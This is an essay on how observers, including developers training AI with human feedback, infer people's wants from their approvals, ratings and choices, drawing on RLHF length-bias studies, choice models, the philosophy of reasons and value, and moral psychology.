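# Inferring What People Want from Why They Approve or Disapprove

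## From a person's reaction to what the person wants

People work out what others want largely by watching what they approve and disapprove of. A parent sees a child push away a plate of fish and stops buying fish. A shopkeeper notices which jacket sells and orders more. Economists have long inferred consumers' preferences from their purchases, which they call revealed preference. Developers of AI systems now make the same kind of inference on a large scale. They pay people to compare a system's answers, then train the system to give more answers like the ones those people picked.

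Each of these observers starts from a reaction, meaning an observable sign of approval or disapproval such as a choice, a rating, a correction or a word of blame. The observer then infers a want, or aim, meaning something the person cares about for its own sake. The inference often succeeds, but it goes wrong when something other than the supposed want caused the reaction, and the observer usually cannot see the cause.

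### One choice and four explanations

Suppose a company pays an annotator to compare AI answers. She sees the question "What are the health benefits of regular exercise?" and two answers. One names three benefits (a healthier heart, stronger muscles, less stress) in ten words, and the other names the same three in about forty. She picks the longer one.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives this pair as an example of padding. The long version does add a few details, such as thirty minutes of exercise a day, which shows how hard it is to vary only length. But suppose the extra words added no content. Her click would still have several possible causes, and they point to different wants.

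| Why she picked the long answer | What she wants | What would change her choice |
|---|---|---|
| She likes to have things spelled out in detail | Long, explicit answers | Very little; she would pick it at home, unpaid |
| She takes length as a sign of effort | Careful, correct answers | Learning that the long answer took no extra care |
| She clicked at random | Nothing that concerns the answers | Nothing in particular; next time is a coin toss |
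| She thinks her employer wants long answers | To be paid and rehired | A note from the employer asking for brevity |

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that one user may prefer a detailed answer that another finds too verbose. It also lists the impression that longer answers are more helpful as a common error in preference data. A click on the longer answer may therefore express a taste or a mistake, and an observer can tell which only by knowing why the person clicked. People also click mindlessly, as Kleinberg and Mullainathan observed in *The Inversion Problem* (2023).

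As for the employer, Bharadwaj and colleagues recruited most of their own raters through Prolific, an online marketplace for study participants, and took only people with approval ratings of at least 99%. In the instructions, the researchers warned raters that they could not accept submissions whose written justifications lacked detail. A rater who wanted to protect a 99% approval rating might well conclude that these researchers like detail. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, a survey of 95 papers, that researchers can influence feedback just by writing the guidelines.

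Outside the example, people choose the longer answer somewhat more often than chance. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that always picking the longer answer matched the human choice 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, a collection of human comparisons between answers to open-ended questions. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) also reports a consistent but modest lean toward longer answers. These are correlations, though, and the answers in each pair differ in much besides length.

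*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of length by changing it directly. An AI model wrote legal work products at three intended levels of quality, and practising lawyers compared them in pairs. The better output was nearly always longer. For 300 of these comparisons, the researchers had the model rewrite the weaker output to be longer than the excellent one by about as many words as it had previously been shorter. When the same lawyers judged the pairs again, the excellent output's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

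If the reversal changed only the contribution of length, then half the drop, 13.3 percentage points, measures that contribution, and everything else about the excellent outputs adds 7 points above an even split. These estimates are imprecise because only twelve lawyers took part in the second round. Yang and colleagues also decline to call the 13.3 points a bias, because a longer output may contain more useful analysis. Their experiment shows that length, or something that came with it, influenced the lawyers, but not whether they like length, trust it as a sign of care, or found more of value in the longer text.

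### The links of the inference

The annotator's click sits in the middle of a chain, and an observer has to travel back along it:

aims and beliefs → evaluation → reaction → record → the observer's estimate of the aims

She might want sound health advice and believe that thorough writers write at length. Together, that aim and belief make the long answer seem better to her, which is her evaluation. But her evaluation is only one influence on what she clicks. She may be tired, hurrying to finish, or anxious to please, and so click against her evaluation or without having formed one.

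The record of a reaction contains less information than the reaction itself. In a typical comparison, the software stores only which of two answers won. Kirk and colleagues found that most such studies don't let annotators say that neither answer is good. If one annotator admires the longer answer, and another dislikes both but dislikes the longer one slightly less, the database stores the same entry for each.

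Inferring what people want from their recorded reactions introduces its own errors. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, built a tool that finds which features of an answer are associated with winning or losing. In one dataset, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability won 34 percentage points less often. The annotators were probably rejecting these answers as irrelevant, because when the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked. An observer who saw only the votes could easily conclude that the annotators did not care about the environment, although three quarters of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

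Kleinberg and Mullainathan call inferring what a person wants from their behaviour an inversion problem, and they compare it to sonar. A submarine's instruments measure how long a sound takes to return. Converting that time into the distance to the nearest object requires the physics of sound in water, which depends on temperature, pressure and salinity. Similarly, they argue, an observer needs a psychological account of how mental states turn into behaviour, and more data alone will not supply one. In their view, the impression that anyone can read behaviour directly is an illusion.

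### Reaction, preference, want and welfare

In ordinary speech, "she prefers the long answer" can describe a click, a ranking or a want, and these can differ. A preference is a person's ranking of options, and it depends on her beliefs about the options as well as on her aims. An annotator who takes length as a sign of effort sincerely prefers the long answer, but she wants care rather than length. If she learns that both answers took the same care, she stops preferring the long one but still wants careful answers.

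What is good for the person is a separate question. Kleinberg and Mullainathan imagine a "smart pantry" that learns from what its owner eats and restocks accordingly. The owner has a weakness for Doritos and has compromised on a few small bags. The pantry detects that Doritos vanish whenever they are in the house, so it orders bigger bags, and then more of them. It predicts the owner's eating very well, but the owner now eats more Doritos than they want to and is worse off. One could object that the craving is also a want, and accounts differ on which of the two desires counts as what the person really wants. On any of these accounts, how many Doritos the owner eats is not enough to settle the question.

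Medical advice makes the gap more serious. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) examined pairwise comparisons of AI answers to clinical cases. The winning answers were systematically longer, and answers with higher preference scores tended to do worse on the criteria that bear on safety. An observer who took preference as a measure of the patient's good would have steered the wrong way. (Philosophers draw a related line between the reason that explains a reaction, the reason the person acted on and the reason that would justify it.)

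### How AI training uses reactions

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to get a high score from a rule called the reward function. The rule is easy to write for chess: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw. But nobody can write one for most of what people want from an AI system. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert contrasts asking who the president of the United States is, which has a right answer, with asking which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better. For questions like the second, developers use human ratings as an indirect measure of the reward they cannot specify.

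In rough outline, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with a language model that can already produce fluent text, which developers often train further on examples of good answers. The model writes several answers to each of many prompts, and annotators compare them. Developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers that annotators picked. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before. The annotators see only a small sample of answers, and the reward model scores the rest using whatever it learned from their choices.

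That can turn a slight bias into a strong one. When Singhal and colleagues ran this procedure on the WebGPT comparisons, average answer length rose from 100 to 230 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The shift towards longer answers accounted for about 98% of the gain in reward.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) estimates a reward function from what people do, usually over a sequence of steps, rather than from their verdicts on something else. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the method alongside its counterpart in economics. Researchers in both fields start by assuming that people choose actions to maximise their expected reward, given their beliefs about what each action leads to. They then search for a reward function that would explain the observed behaviour.

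The largest reported application of this approach treated 110 million Google Maps trips as evidence of what travellers want. It estimated how they trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. But a driver may take the coast road because they love the view or because they missed a turn, and if we assume that people choose what they find rewarding, we count both as evidence that the driver prefers the coast road.

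### The standard choice rule

Both methods need a rule that connects reward to behaviour while allowing for some inconsistency, since people faced with the same pair twice do not always choose the same way. The usual one, for a choice between two options, is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(R(A) − R(B))))

Here P(A over B) is the probability that the person picks A when the alternative is B. The rewards R(A) and R(B) measure how much the person wants each option. exp is the exponential function, and b, which is zero or more, sets how reliably choices follow rewards. At b = 0 the person is equally likely to pick either option, and as b grows, she picks the one with the higher reward almost every time.

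Let A be the long answer with a reward of 2, B the short one with a reward of 1, and b = 1. The difference in reward is 1 and exp(−1) is about 0.37. The rule therefore gives 1/1.37, or about 0.73, so the annotator should pick the long answer about 73 times in 100.

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. With more than two options, the probability of choosing each one is proportional to exp(bR), an assumption AI researchers call Boltzmann rationality. RLHF work commonly leaves b out, which sets it to 1. This doesn't affect predictions, because the probability depends only on the product of b and the difference in reward.

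In training, developers apply the rule in reverse. They see that annotators picked the long answer 73% of the time and conclude that its reward is higher by 1. But suppose 46 of every 100 annotators always picked the long answer because they believed their employer wanted it, and the other 54 clicked at random. The long answer would get 46 votes from the first group and about 27 from the second, for the same total of 73. The rule would then give the same difference in reward, even though none of the annotators cared about length. Developers also can't count on careless answers to cancel out. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found in two sets of ratings that annotators' inconsistency leaned in a particular direction.

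The randomness in the rule also has two readings. The first is that the person makes mistakes, and a higher b means fewer of them. The second, which Rawat and Rust explain is more common among economists, is that she chooses her best option every time but the observer sees only part of what she is responding to. The formula is the same either way, but on the first reading the 27 choices in 100 that went to the short answer are errors, while on the second they are as good a guide to what people want as the other 73.

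A reward model must also infer which features of the long answer earned the reward. In a common version, the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, with weights learned from the training data. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) point out in *From Weights to Words* that two options may differ in thousands of features, and that the standard model treats every difference as an equally plausible cause of the choice. Their example is a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that small classes and the liberal arts influenced the choice, but the standard model doesn't favour that explanation over a preference for names early in the alphabet.

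### What the observer has to know

What must an observer know about the cause of a reaction before the reaction is evidence of what the person wants? A reaction is evidence for one hypothesis about a person's wants over another only if it would have been more probable under the first.

An annotator who picks the longer of two answers may want long answers, or she may want careful answers of whatever length. If she believes that length is a sign of care, she will probably pick the long answer in either case, so her click does not help to decide between the two hypotheses. If she knows that length has nothing to do with care, the click favours the first. The click's value as evidence therefore depends on a belief that the click does not reveal, and collecting more clicks of this kind would not help an observer who does not know what she believes about length. Formal results extend the point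 to whole records of behaviour, which many different combinations of wants and habits of choice fit equally well.

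## Explaining a reaction and justifying it

Suppose an observer finds out exactly what led the annotator to click on the longer answer. The observer can now explain the click, but still doesn't know whether the longer answer deserved to be chosen. People use the word "reason" for what explains the click, for what would justify it, and for what the annotator herself had in mind. Philosophers of action have a separate name for each.

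### Three kinds of reason

In the 2024 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), Maria Alvarez and Jonathan Way define a normative reason as a fact that counts in favour of doing something and so helps to justify it. A motivating reason is a consideration that the person took to favour the action and acted on. An explanatory reason is whatever in fact explains what the person did.

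Their main example is Othello, who kills his wife Desdemona after Iago tricks him into thinking her unfaithful. Othello has no normative reason to kill her, since she is faithful, and infidelity would hardly justify murder anyway. Her supposed infidelity motivates him, but his belief in it explains the killing. On a common view, the infidelity itself cannot explain anything because it never happened. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* adds that Othello's jealousy also explains the killing, although he does not think his jealousy counts in favour of it.

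In everyday cases too, what explains an action may not be what the person thinks justifies it. *How many kinds of reasons?* (Alvarez, 2009) describes Fred, who gives a lot to charity because he is generous but does not think his generosity is what makes giving right. If Angie misses a party because she forgot about it, her forgetting explains her absence, but she had no motivating reason for it, so it would be a mistake to treat her absence as a judgment of the party.

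A single fact can also play all three roles. Alvarez describes a patient, Jess, who has an operation the next day. The nurse cites the operation to show that Jess ought to fast, and Jess cites it to explain to a friend why she won't come to dinner. The three names therefore describe the role a reason plays in a particular case, and any fact could in principle play any of the three.

The motivating reason is often the most informative one for someone trying to infer what a person wants. Alvarez (2008), in *Reasons and the ambiguity of ‘belief’*, imagines giving money to a cousin who claims to need it for rent but actually wants a plasma television. The giver later discovers that the cousin didn't need the money, though it is still true that the giver believed him. Alvarez calls the supposed need an apparent reason, which is no more a reason than a fake Vermeer is a Vermeer. Other philosophers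 count a false consideration as the giver's reason. On either view, an observer can tell from the supposed need that the giver wanted to help with the rent, and probably wouldn't have given the money if they had known about the television.

Philosophers disagree about whether people who act for a reason must see something good in what they do. Alvarez and Way discuss a man who turns on radios from a brute urge, seeing nothing good in it, and people who hit an appliance that won't work. Many philosophers deny that the man with the radios acts for a reason. If they are right, a person can react on purpose, and the reaction can have an explanation, even though the person did not act on any consideration that an observer could infer.

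### From actions to approval

Most of this literature concerns actions, but people can also have reasons for approving. Alvarez and Way point out that a coming election may be a reason both to register to vote and to fear that things will get worse. The fact seems to support the action and the emotion in the same way. Alvarez also writes of reasons to believe, to want and to feel anger.

Suppose an annotator reads an answer that gives a correct painkiller dose of 500 milligrams, but she misreads it as 5,000 and marks the answer down. Her motivating reason is that the dose is dangerous, and the explanatory reason is that she misread the number. No normative reason supports her verdict, because the dose is safe. Her rating is still good evidence that she wants people to get safe doses, provided the observer knows about the misreading. If a colleague who has stopped paying attention clicks at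 random and happens to approve the answer, his verdict is correct but isn't evidence of what he wants.

So a reaction can reveal what someone wants even when it is unjustified, and a reaction that fits the facts can reveal nothing about what they want. An observer who keeps only the correct ratings would discard the first annotator's rating and keep the second's.

### What people would approve of under suitable conditions

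An observer who knows what caused someone's approval knows something about that person. To conclude from this that the thing approved of is good, the observer needs a further premise that connects approval with value. Philosophers have proposed two main kinds of premise.

In *Dispositional Theories of Value*, a symposium by Smith, Lewis and Johnston (1989), Michael Smith describes theories that analyse value as a disposition to take a favourable attitude towards something under suitable conditions. David Lewis proposes a schematic version, in which something of the right category is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He admits that this leaves much to fill in, including what valuing is, which conditions are ideal, and who "we" are. He answers that to value something is to desire to desire it, and that conditions are ideal when a person has the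 fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing. On Lewis's account, the owner of the smart pantry, who wants Doritos but would rather not want them, does not value them.

If a dispositional theory is right, people's reactions under suitable conditions determine what is valuable, and the cause of an actual reaction matters because it shows whether the conditions were suitable. Smith quotes the philosopher Michael Stocker on how tiredness, illness, apathy or despair can take away people's desire for things they still see as good. Smith thinks people in this state are not motivated as a perfectly rational person would be. A bored annotator's lack of enthusiasm for a careful answer would then be a poor guide to the answer's value, and even to whether she judges it good.

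The theory is circular if it defines suitable conditions as whatever makes people approve of good things. If the conditions are purely descriptive, such as being rested and well informed, someone can always ask why the verdicts of a person who meets them should carry authority. Lewis's vivid acquaintance is a descriptive condition and faces this question, since a person might imagine cruelty very vividly and come to want it.

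People's responses may also fail to converge. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, considers cases where something would elicit the right response from some of us but not others. This is awkward for a theory of what is good for everyone, but much less so for an observer who only wants to know what one person wants, because "we" can then refer to that person alone.

### What merits approval

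The rival premise is that value depends on which attitudes are fitting. McHugh and Way write in *Fittingness First* that, on the fitting-attitude account, for something to be good is for it to be fitting to value it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* uses being lovable as an example. A lovable person is one who merits love, not just one whom people do or could love.

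The cause of an attitude may be irrelevant to whether the attitude is fitting. Suppose a reader laughs at a joke only because she has had two glasses of wine. The wine explains her laughter, but if the joke is funny, her amusement is still fitting. Likewise, a psychologist could fully explain why an audience laughed without showing that the joke deserved it.

On a popular view, what makes an attitude fitting is that there is sufficient reason for it. Cosker Rowland (2017), in *Reasons or fittingness first*, describes a problem with this view. If an evil demon will punish us unless we admire it, we seem to have sufficient reason to admire it. If being good consists in there being sufficient reason for favourable attitudes, the demon is good, which is absurd. The threat is a reason to admire the demon, but it does not come from anything valuable about the demon. Philosophers call this the wrong-kind-of-reason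 problem. *The Relevance of the Wrong Kind of Reasons* says that a 2004 paper by Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen, *The Strike of the Demon*, shaped the current debate.

Some philosophers reply that the threat is at most a reason to try to admire the demon, not a reason to admire it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Three Strategies for Solving the Wrong Kind of Reasons Problem* compares this with Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because of what we stand to gain. On this reply, the prospect of heaven might be a reason to get oneself to believe, but it isn't a reason for the belief. McHugh and Way instead treat fittingness as basic and explain reasons in terms of it, so the demon's threat cannot make admiration fitting. The drawback is that fittingness then has no further definition to consult when someone is unsure whether a given consideration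 bears on it.

The problem can also arise without demons. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* considers the idea that people who desire happiness are less likely to get it. If this is true, it is a good reason not to desire happiness, but it doesn't show that happiness is undesirable.

Annotators face a milder version of the demon. The demon demands real admiration, whereas an employer pays for clicks and cannot check whether they reflect the annotator's attitude. An annotator who expects a bonus for favouring long answers has a reason to click on them even if she still finds them tedious. An observer who read her click as approval would then be mistaken. If she eventually came to like long answers because of the bonus, the observer would be right about her attitude, but the bonus would still be no evidence that long answers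 are better.

In *The Moralistic Fallacy* (2000), Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson identified a related mistake, which is to infer that an emotion is unfitting from the fact that it would be wrong to feel it. A cruel joke may be funny even though it may be wrong to be amused by it. In a gentler example from Alvarez and Way, a joke's being funny is a reason to tell it, but the embarrassment it would cause someone is a stronger reason not to. The embarrassment makes it wrong to tell the joke but doesn't make the joke any less funny.

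This mistake is easy to make with ratings when one score is used for several purposes. If annotators must mark down offensive jokes, a low score may come from someone who found the joke very funny. A developer who used these scores to teach a system about humour would teach it that offensive jokes aren't funny.

### When the cause undermines the attitude

Learning the cause of an attitude does sometimes seem to discredit it. Philosophers call an argument that works this way a debunking argument. In his 2011 article *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, Guy Kahane sets out the usual form. The first premise identifies what caused a belief, the second is that this cause does not track the truth, and the conclusion is that the belief is unjustified.

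Alvarez and Way's example of a stopped clock, which they use for another purpose, shows how this works and how little it proves. A man sees that the clock shows five and leaves for his appointment. By luck, it is five. When he learns that the clock has stopped, he loses his grounds for thinking it is five, but he has learned nothing about what time it is and needs to look at another clock.

A cause can also vindicate. Suppose a lawyer prefers one of two briefs because she noticed that the other relies on an overturned case. The cause of her preference is a feature that makes the brief better, so learning the cause should increase our confidence in her verdict. A useful test is whether her reaction would have been different if the merit had been missing. The lawyers in the *JudgmentBench* experiment often changed their verdicts when the lengths changed, but that undermines them as judges of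 quality only if the extra length contained nothing of use. Knowing the cause is therefore not enough for a debunking argument. One also has to know which features matter, and that is a question about value. (Experiments on moral judgement, which vary one feature of a case at a time, can supply the causal half.)

Sharon Street applied this kind of argument to values in general. Her 2006 paper *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* starts from the claim that natural selection has strongly influenced what people care about, such as their own survival and their children. Street asks realists, who hold that some things are valuable whatever anyone's attitudes are, whether selection pushed our attitudes towards these independent truths. If it did not, our values could be even roughly correct only by a remarkable coincidence. A realist might reply that it did, because our ancestors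 did better by grasping the truth. Street answers that it is simpler to suppose that creatures who cared for their children left more descendants, whether or not children matter.

Street concludes that realism is wrong and that value depends on the attitudes of those who do the valuing, not that children don't matter. Realists can reply that reflection has corrected much of what evolution gave us, or that survival and the care of children really are good, so selection pushed us towards the truth without aiming at it. Street thinks the second reply begs the question, because it relies on the evaluative judgements under suspicion. Realists respond that nobody can check any faculty, including sight, without relying on it somewhere.

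Kahane points out that such arguments assume there is a truth for a process to miss. If what someone ultimately cares about determines what is good for her, a strange history cannot make her caring mistaken. Writers have used evolutionary debunking against particular moral intuitions they distrust, but Kahane warns that it is hard to confine to those, because evolution probably also shaped the intuitions they rely on.

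Suppose a woman loves long walks because her father took her on them. This history doesn't show that she is mistaken in wanting to walk, because in wanting to, she isn't claiming anything about the world beyond herself. It would count against her only if she held that walking is the best pastime and offered her enthusiasm as proof. But her beliefs about what she wants can be false. If she says she loves walking but goes only when her father is in town, the cause of her walks suggests that what she wants is his company.

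### What she wants and what she ought to want

An observer can find out what someone wants without deciding whether it is worth wanting. Smith recounts an example from the philosopher Philippa Foot. A man wants to go home, so we tell him he should take the noon train. Just before noon he stops wanting to go home, and we withdraw the advice because it depended only on what he wanted. But if we tell him he shouldn't be cruel, we don't withdraw that when we learn that kindness would serve none of his desires.

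This kind of advice still needs a standard for error. An earlier version of the encyclopedia entry discusses Bernard Williams's case of a person, there called Sam, who orders a gin and tonic and gets a glass of petrol and ice, which he believes is gin. By raising the glass, Sam shows he is willing to drink what is in it, but anyone would say that he wants gin and is making a mistake. We can say so without any view on whether gin is good for him, because we are measuring his action against his own aim. Philosophers agree about what Sam wants, though they disagree about whether he has a normative reason to drink, given how reasonable his belief is.

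In harder cases, what we conclude a person wants depends heavily on the standard we use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2009), a predecessor of Alvarez and Way's entry, opens with Galahad, who is sticking pins in the Paraguayan flag. He has a murderous hatred of Paraguayans, and an acquaintance who hopes to make his bigotry harmless has persuaded him that this is the most efficient way to destroy them. What Galahad wants is clear, and nothing justifies it. If we treat only his belief about the pins as a mistake, we conclude that he wants Paraguayans dead and has chosen a poor method. But he also believes that Paraguayans are evil. If that belief is also a mistake and his hatred depends on it, correcting his errors might leave him with no wish to harm anyone.

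The facts about Galahad's mind are the same on both readings. The two readings differ in which of his beliefs the observer corrects before asking what he wants, and in whether his hatred would survive the correction. Psychology can help predict whether the hatred would survive, but it cannot by itself determine which beliefs to correct.

### Felt reward as evidence of one's own values

People face the same problem with themselves. They say things like "I thought I wanted that, but then I tried it and it was pretty dull", which suggests that they have beliefs about their own values and revise them. In *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, Wentworth and Lorell (2024) propose that people base these revisions on reward, the brain's own signals of liking and disliking, and treat it as they would any other evidence.

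Their example is a person who tries escamoles, enjoys them, and concludes that they are good. When someone tells him that escamoles are ant larvae, he feels disgust and lowers his estimate of how good they are. Someone else tells him that they are very healthy, and he raises his estimate without any new feeling, because he already believes that he values health. Finally, he reflects that he has an automatic aversion to putting insects in his mouth. Because this aversion explains the disgust, the disgust is weaker evidence of his values, and he partly reverses the downgrade it caused.

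Statisticians call that last step explaining away. Lorell compares it to a wet pavement, which suggests rain until one notices that the sprinklers are on. Suppose there is a 20% chance that eating escamoles goes against the person's values and, independently, a 50% chance that he has an automatic aversion to insects. Either one always causes disgust, and nothing else does. The probability of disgust is then 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. Once he feels disgust, the chance that eating escamoles goes against his values rises to 0.2/0.6, or about 33%. When he learns that he has the aversion, that chance falls back to 20%.

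The chance that he disvalues escamoles does not fall below 20%. As with the stopped clock, finding another cause for the disgust takes away evidence that he disvalues them without adding any that he values them. If the aversion caused disgust only 80% of the time, the disgust would still be slight evidence that he disvalues them, and the chance would be 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8), or about 24%.

In a follow-up essay, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and Lorell consider why the aversion to insects is not simply one of his values. They say that a person's values exist to the extent that a single consistent valuation compactly describes many of his reward signals. If half of a television screen turns blue, viewers conclude that the set is broken, not that the object on it has become half blue, because sets often break that way. Similarly, a person who feels the rush of a drug can conclude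 that something is interfering with his rewards. A lasting shift, such as the one that comes with having children, is better described as a change in values. Someone who thought he wanted power but finds that he was always squeamish about trampling on others has instead learned about values he already had.

This makes the standard for error definite, but a compact description is not necessarily authoritative. Someone who has taken a drug daily for thirty years has very regular rewards, and the shortest account of him may include a love of the drug. One commenter on the follow-up pointed out that some users say the drug is awesome and that they value it, while others say it has hijacked them. The commenter thought the difference was in how each user feels about the idea of being someone who takes it. Another commenter worried about values that come from childhood friends or a new political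 community, because people may be unsure whether they endorse those values even when they look back.

Another objection is that this links reward with value too closely. Scratching an itchy nose is rewarding, yet hardly anyone would list it among their values. Wentworth and Lorell could answer that it is a very small value, since a scratched itch is better than an unscratched one if nothing else is at stake. But most people would be just as content if the itch disappeared, while someone who deeply wants children would not be content if a doctor removed the wish. This suggests that people want some things only to relieve a desire, and care about others in a way that makes them want to keep the desire too.

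One proposal is that reward is the evidence from which we learn about our values. A commenter raised the case of a sadist who feels good whenever he hurts somebody but does not endorse hurting people and avoids it. The proposal can accommodate him because it treats reward as evidence of values, not as the values themselves, and he may have an explanation for his pleasure that does not involve his values. It still needs an account of why his reluctance is better evidence than his pleasure. Lewis would answer that the sadist does not want to have the desire to hurt people, but this answer relies on a view about which attitudes have authority. Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues more generally that we leave something out if we identify a person's values with the rewards, or the expected values of actions, that the mind represents.

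### What annotators are for

Whether a cause spoils a rating depends on the rating's purpose. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that developers of AI systems seldom state this purpose, and distinguishes three roles an annotator might have.

In the role of extension, annotators apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. If the designers disagree with a rating, they have no reason to defer to it. Coyne finds this role in the paper on InstructGPT, an early OpenAI system trained with RLHF. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the system to their own preferences, and one criterion for choosing annotators was at least 75% agreement with the researchers.

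When annotators serve as evidence, they help designers find something out, so designers would be irrational to ignore them. Designers may want to learn a fact, such as whether a dose is correct, or a community's views, such as whether most people would find a word offensive. Coyne puts an early Anthropic project in this category because its researchers mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit.

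Annotators acting as authorities have some right to decide how the system behaves, so their ratings give designers a reason to act even if the designers remain convinced that the verdict is wrong. Coyne thinks a lone crowdworker has no such right. A random or representative group might have it, as a kind of small legislature, if the developer agrees to be bound by its decisions.

An annotator may pick the longer answer because she thinks her employer likes length or because she likes it herself. Coyne's distinctions imply that each cause should be assessed differently depending on the annotator's role.

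| Her role | She thinks her employer likes length | She likes length herself |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | What the role asks for, if she has guessed right | An error, unless the designers share her taste |
| Give evidence about a fact | Irrelevant to the fact | Irrelevant to the fact |
| Give evidence about a community's preferences | Misleading, because she reports someone else's view | One useful data point, if the sample is representative |
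| Exercise authority | A failure of the independence that gives her vote its standing | A legitimate vote, even if others find it odd |

An observer who wants to know what the annotator herself wants would discard her guess about her employer, while a designer who hired her to extend company policy would value that guess. The quality of her reasons matters least when the question is whether her judgement has authority. Voters don't have to justify their tastes for their votes to count, although Coyne adds that an annotator judging harmfulness must still apply some reasonable view of harmfulness. Her vote would presumably still be undermined if she were bribed or misunderstood the question, because it would not then express her judgement.

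Designers should check the ratings differently in each case. If annotators extend the designers' judgement or report facts, disagreement between them is a sign of error, so it makes sense to measure how often they agree. If they represent a varied population, disagreement is part of what the designers are trying to learn. Coyne warns against removing outlying annotators in that case, because this silences the minorities a representative sample should include.

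Some combinations are incoherent. For example, annotators cannot exercise independent authority if the designers choose them for agreeing with the designers. But annotators can both report the community's view of harm and extend the designers' judgement if the designers want the system to follow that view.

Coyne argues that in practice annotators often cannot tell which role they have. The InstructGPT instructions asked them to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but did not make clear whether to judge by company policy, their own views or public opinion. The resulting dataset may mix all three, and Coyne suggests that this partly explains why annotators so often disagree.

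Coyne recommends splitting the task into parts and giving each part its own role. Designers could decide for themselves whether a chatbot sounds excited or neutral, ask annotators for evidence about whether a dose is correct, and consult community standards on offensive song lyrics. A representative body would decide whether the system should state who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. Coyne assigns that decision to authority because it raises a question of democratic legitimacy, which the fact of who won does not settle. Designers would still have to weigh the parts against each other, and Coyne acknowledges that choosing the weights raises the same question of whose judgement should count. Anyone who designs a formal procedure for choosing which reactions are authoritative has to answer that question too.

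## What causes approval and disapproval

Psychologists have studied what causes approval and disapproval mainly through moral judgments, which people tend to make quickly and hold firmly. Psychologists disagree about what triggers these judgments, and therefore about what an observer could learn from them.

### Feeling first, reasons afterwards

Lawrence Kohlberg, who dominated moral psychology in the late twentieth century, held that people reach moral judgments by reasoning. He asked people whether a man called Heinz should steal a drug that might save his dying wife, and studied how they justified their answers. If Kohlberg was right, we can learn what someone cares about by asking why she approves of something, because the reasons she gives are the ones that led to her judgment.

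Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, proposed that people usually judge first and reason afterwards. In his social intuitionist model, someone who hears about an event immediately feels approval or disapproval, without being aware of having weighed evidence. Haidt calls this a moral intuition. The person looks for arguments later, often because somebody has asked for them, and does so to defend the judgment they have already made.

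Other people can change a person's intuitions. Haidt thinks their arguments work mostly by prompting a new feeling, and that a friend's disapproval can be enough without any argument. In his example, a friend tells you how Robert mistreated her, and you think worse of Robert without considering his side. Your disapproval is then good evidence that you are her friend, but much weaker evidence of how you want people to behave. Haidt thinks people only rarely reason their way to a new verdict alone.

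Part of his evidence comes from interviews in the United States and Brazil about offensive but harmless acts, such as eating one's dead pet dog. Most participants agreed that nobody was hurt, yet they usually called the acts wrong. Whether an act would bother them predicted their verdicts better than whether they saw harm in it. Richer Philadelphians mostly tolerated such acts if they saw no harm to others, while poorer participants, especially in Brazil, condemned them. An observer who sees someone disapprove might therefore learn more about where that person grew up than about any harm they want to prevent.

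Haidt also relies on studies of motivated reasoning, in which people seek support for a conclusion they favour. The review *Moral judgment as information processing* notes that most of this research concerns people's views of themselves, such as how clever or healthy they are. People have less at stake when they judge a stranger, although the review also finds some motivated reasoning in moral cases. Haidt presented the model as a plausible alternative to Kohlberg's view, not as an established fact.

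### The case of Julie and Mark

The best-known evidence for the model comes from *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000), a departmental report on interviews with about thirty students at the University of Virginia. According to *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, the students judged three stories and considered two requests. The researchers expected them to reason about the first story, the Heinz dilemma, but to quickly condemn the other two, about incest and cannibalism. They also expected the students to quickly refuse the requests, which were to drink juice that had touched a sterilised cockroach and to sign over their souls to the experimenter.

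In the incest story, a brother and sister, Mark and Julie, decide to have sex while on holiday from college. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, decide not to do it again, and keep it secret, which makes them feel closer. When a student condemned them, the interviewer challenged her reasons. If she mentioned inbreeding, he pointed to the contraception, and if she mentioned emotional damage, he pointed out that there was none in the story.

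At first 20% of the students said that what Julie and Mark did was OK, and by the end 32% did. The other 68% still condemned it, and Haidt reports that many people eventually say something like "I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong." Haidt calls this moral dumbfounding, and argues that people's verdicts cannot depend on reasons they have given up.

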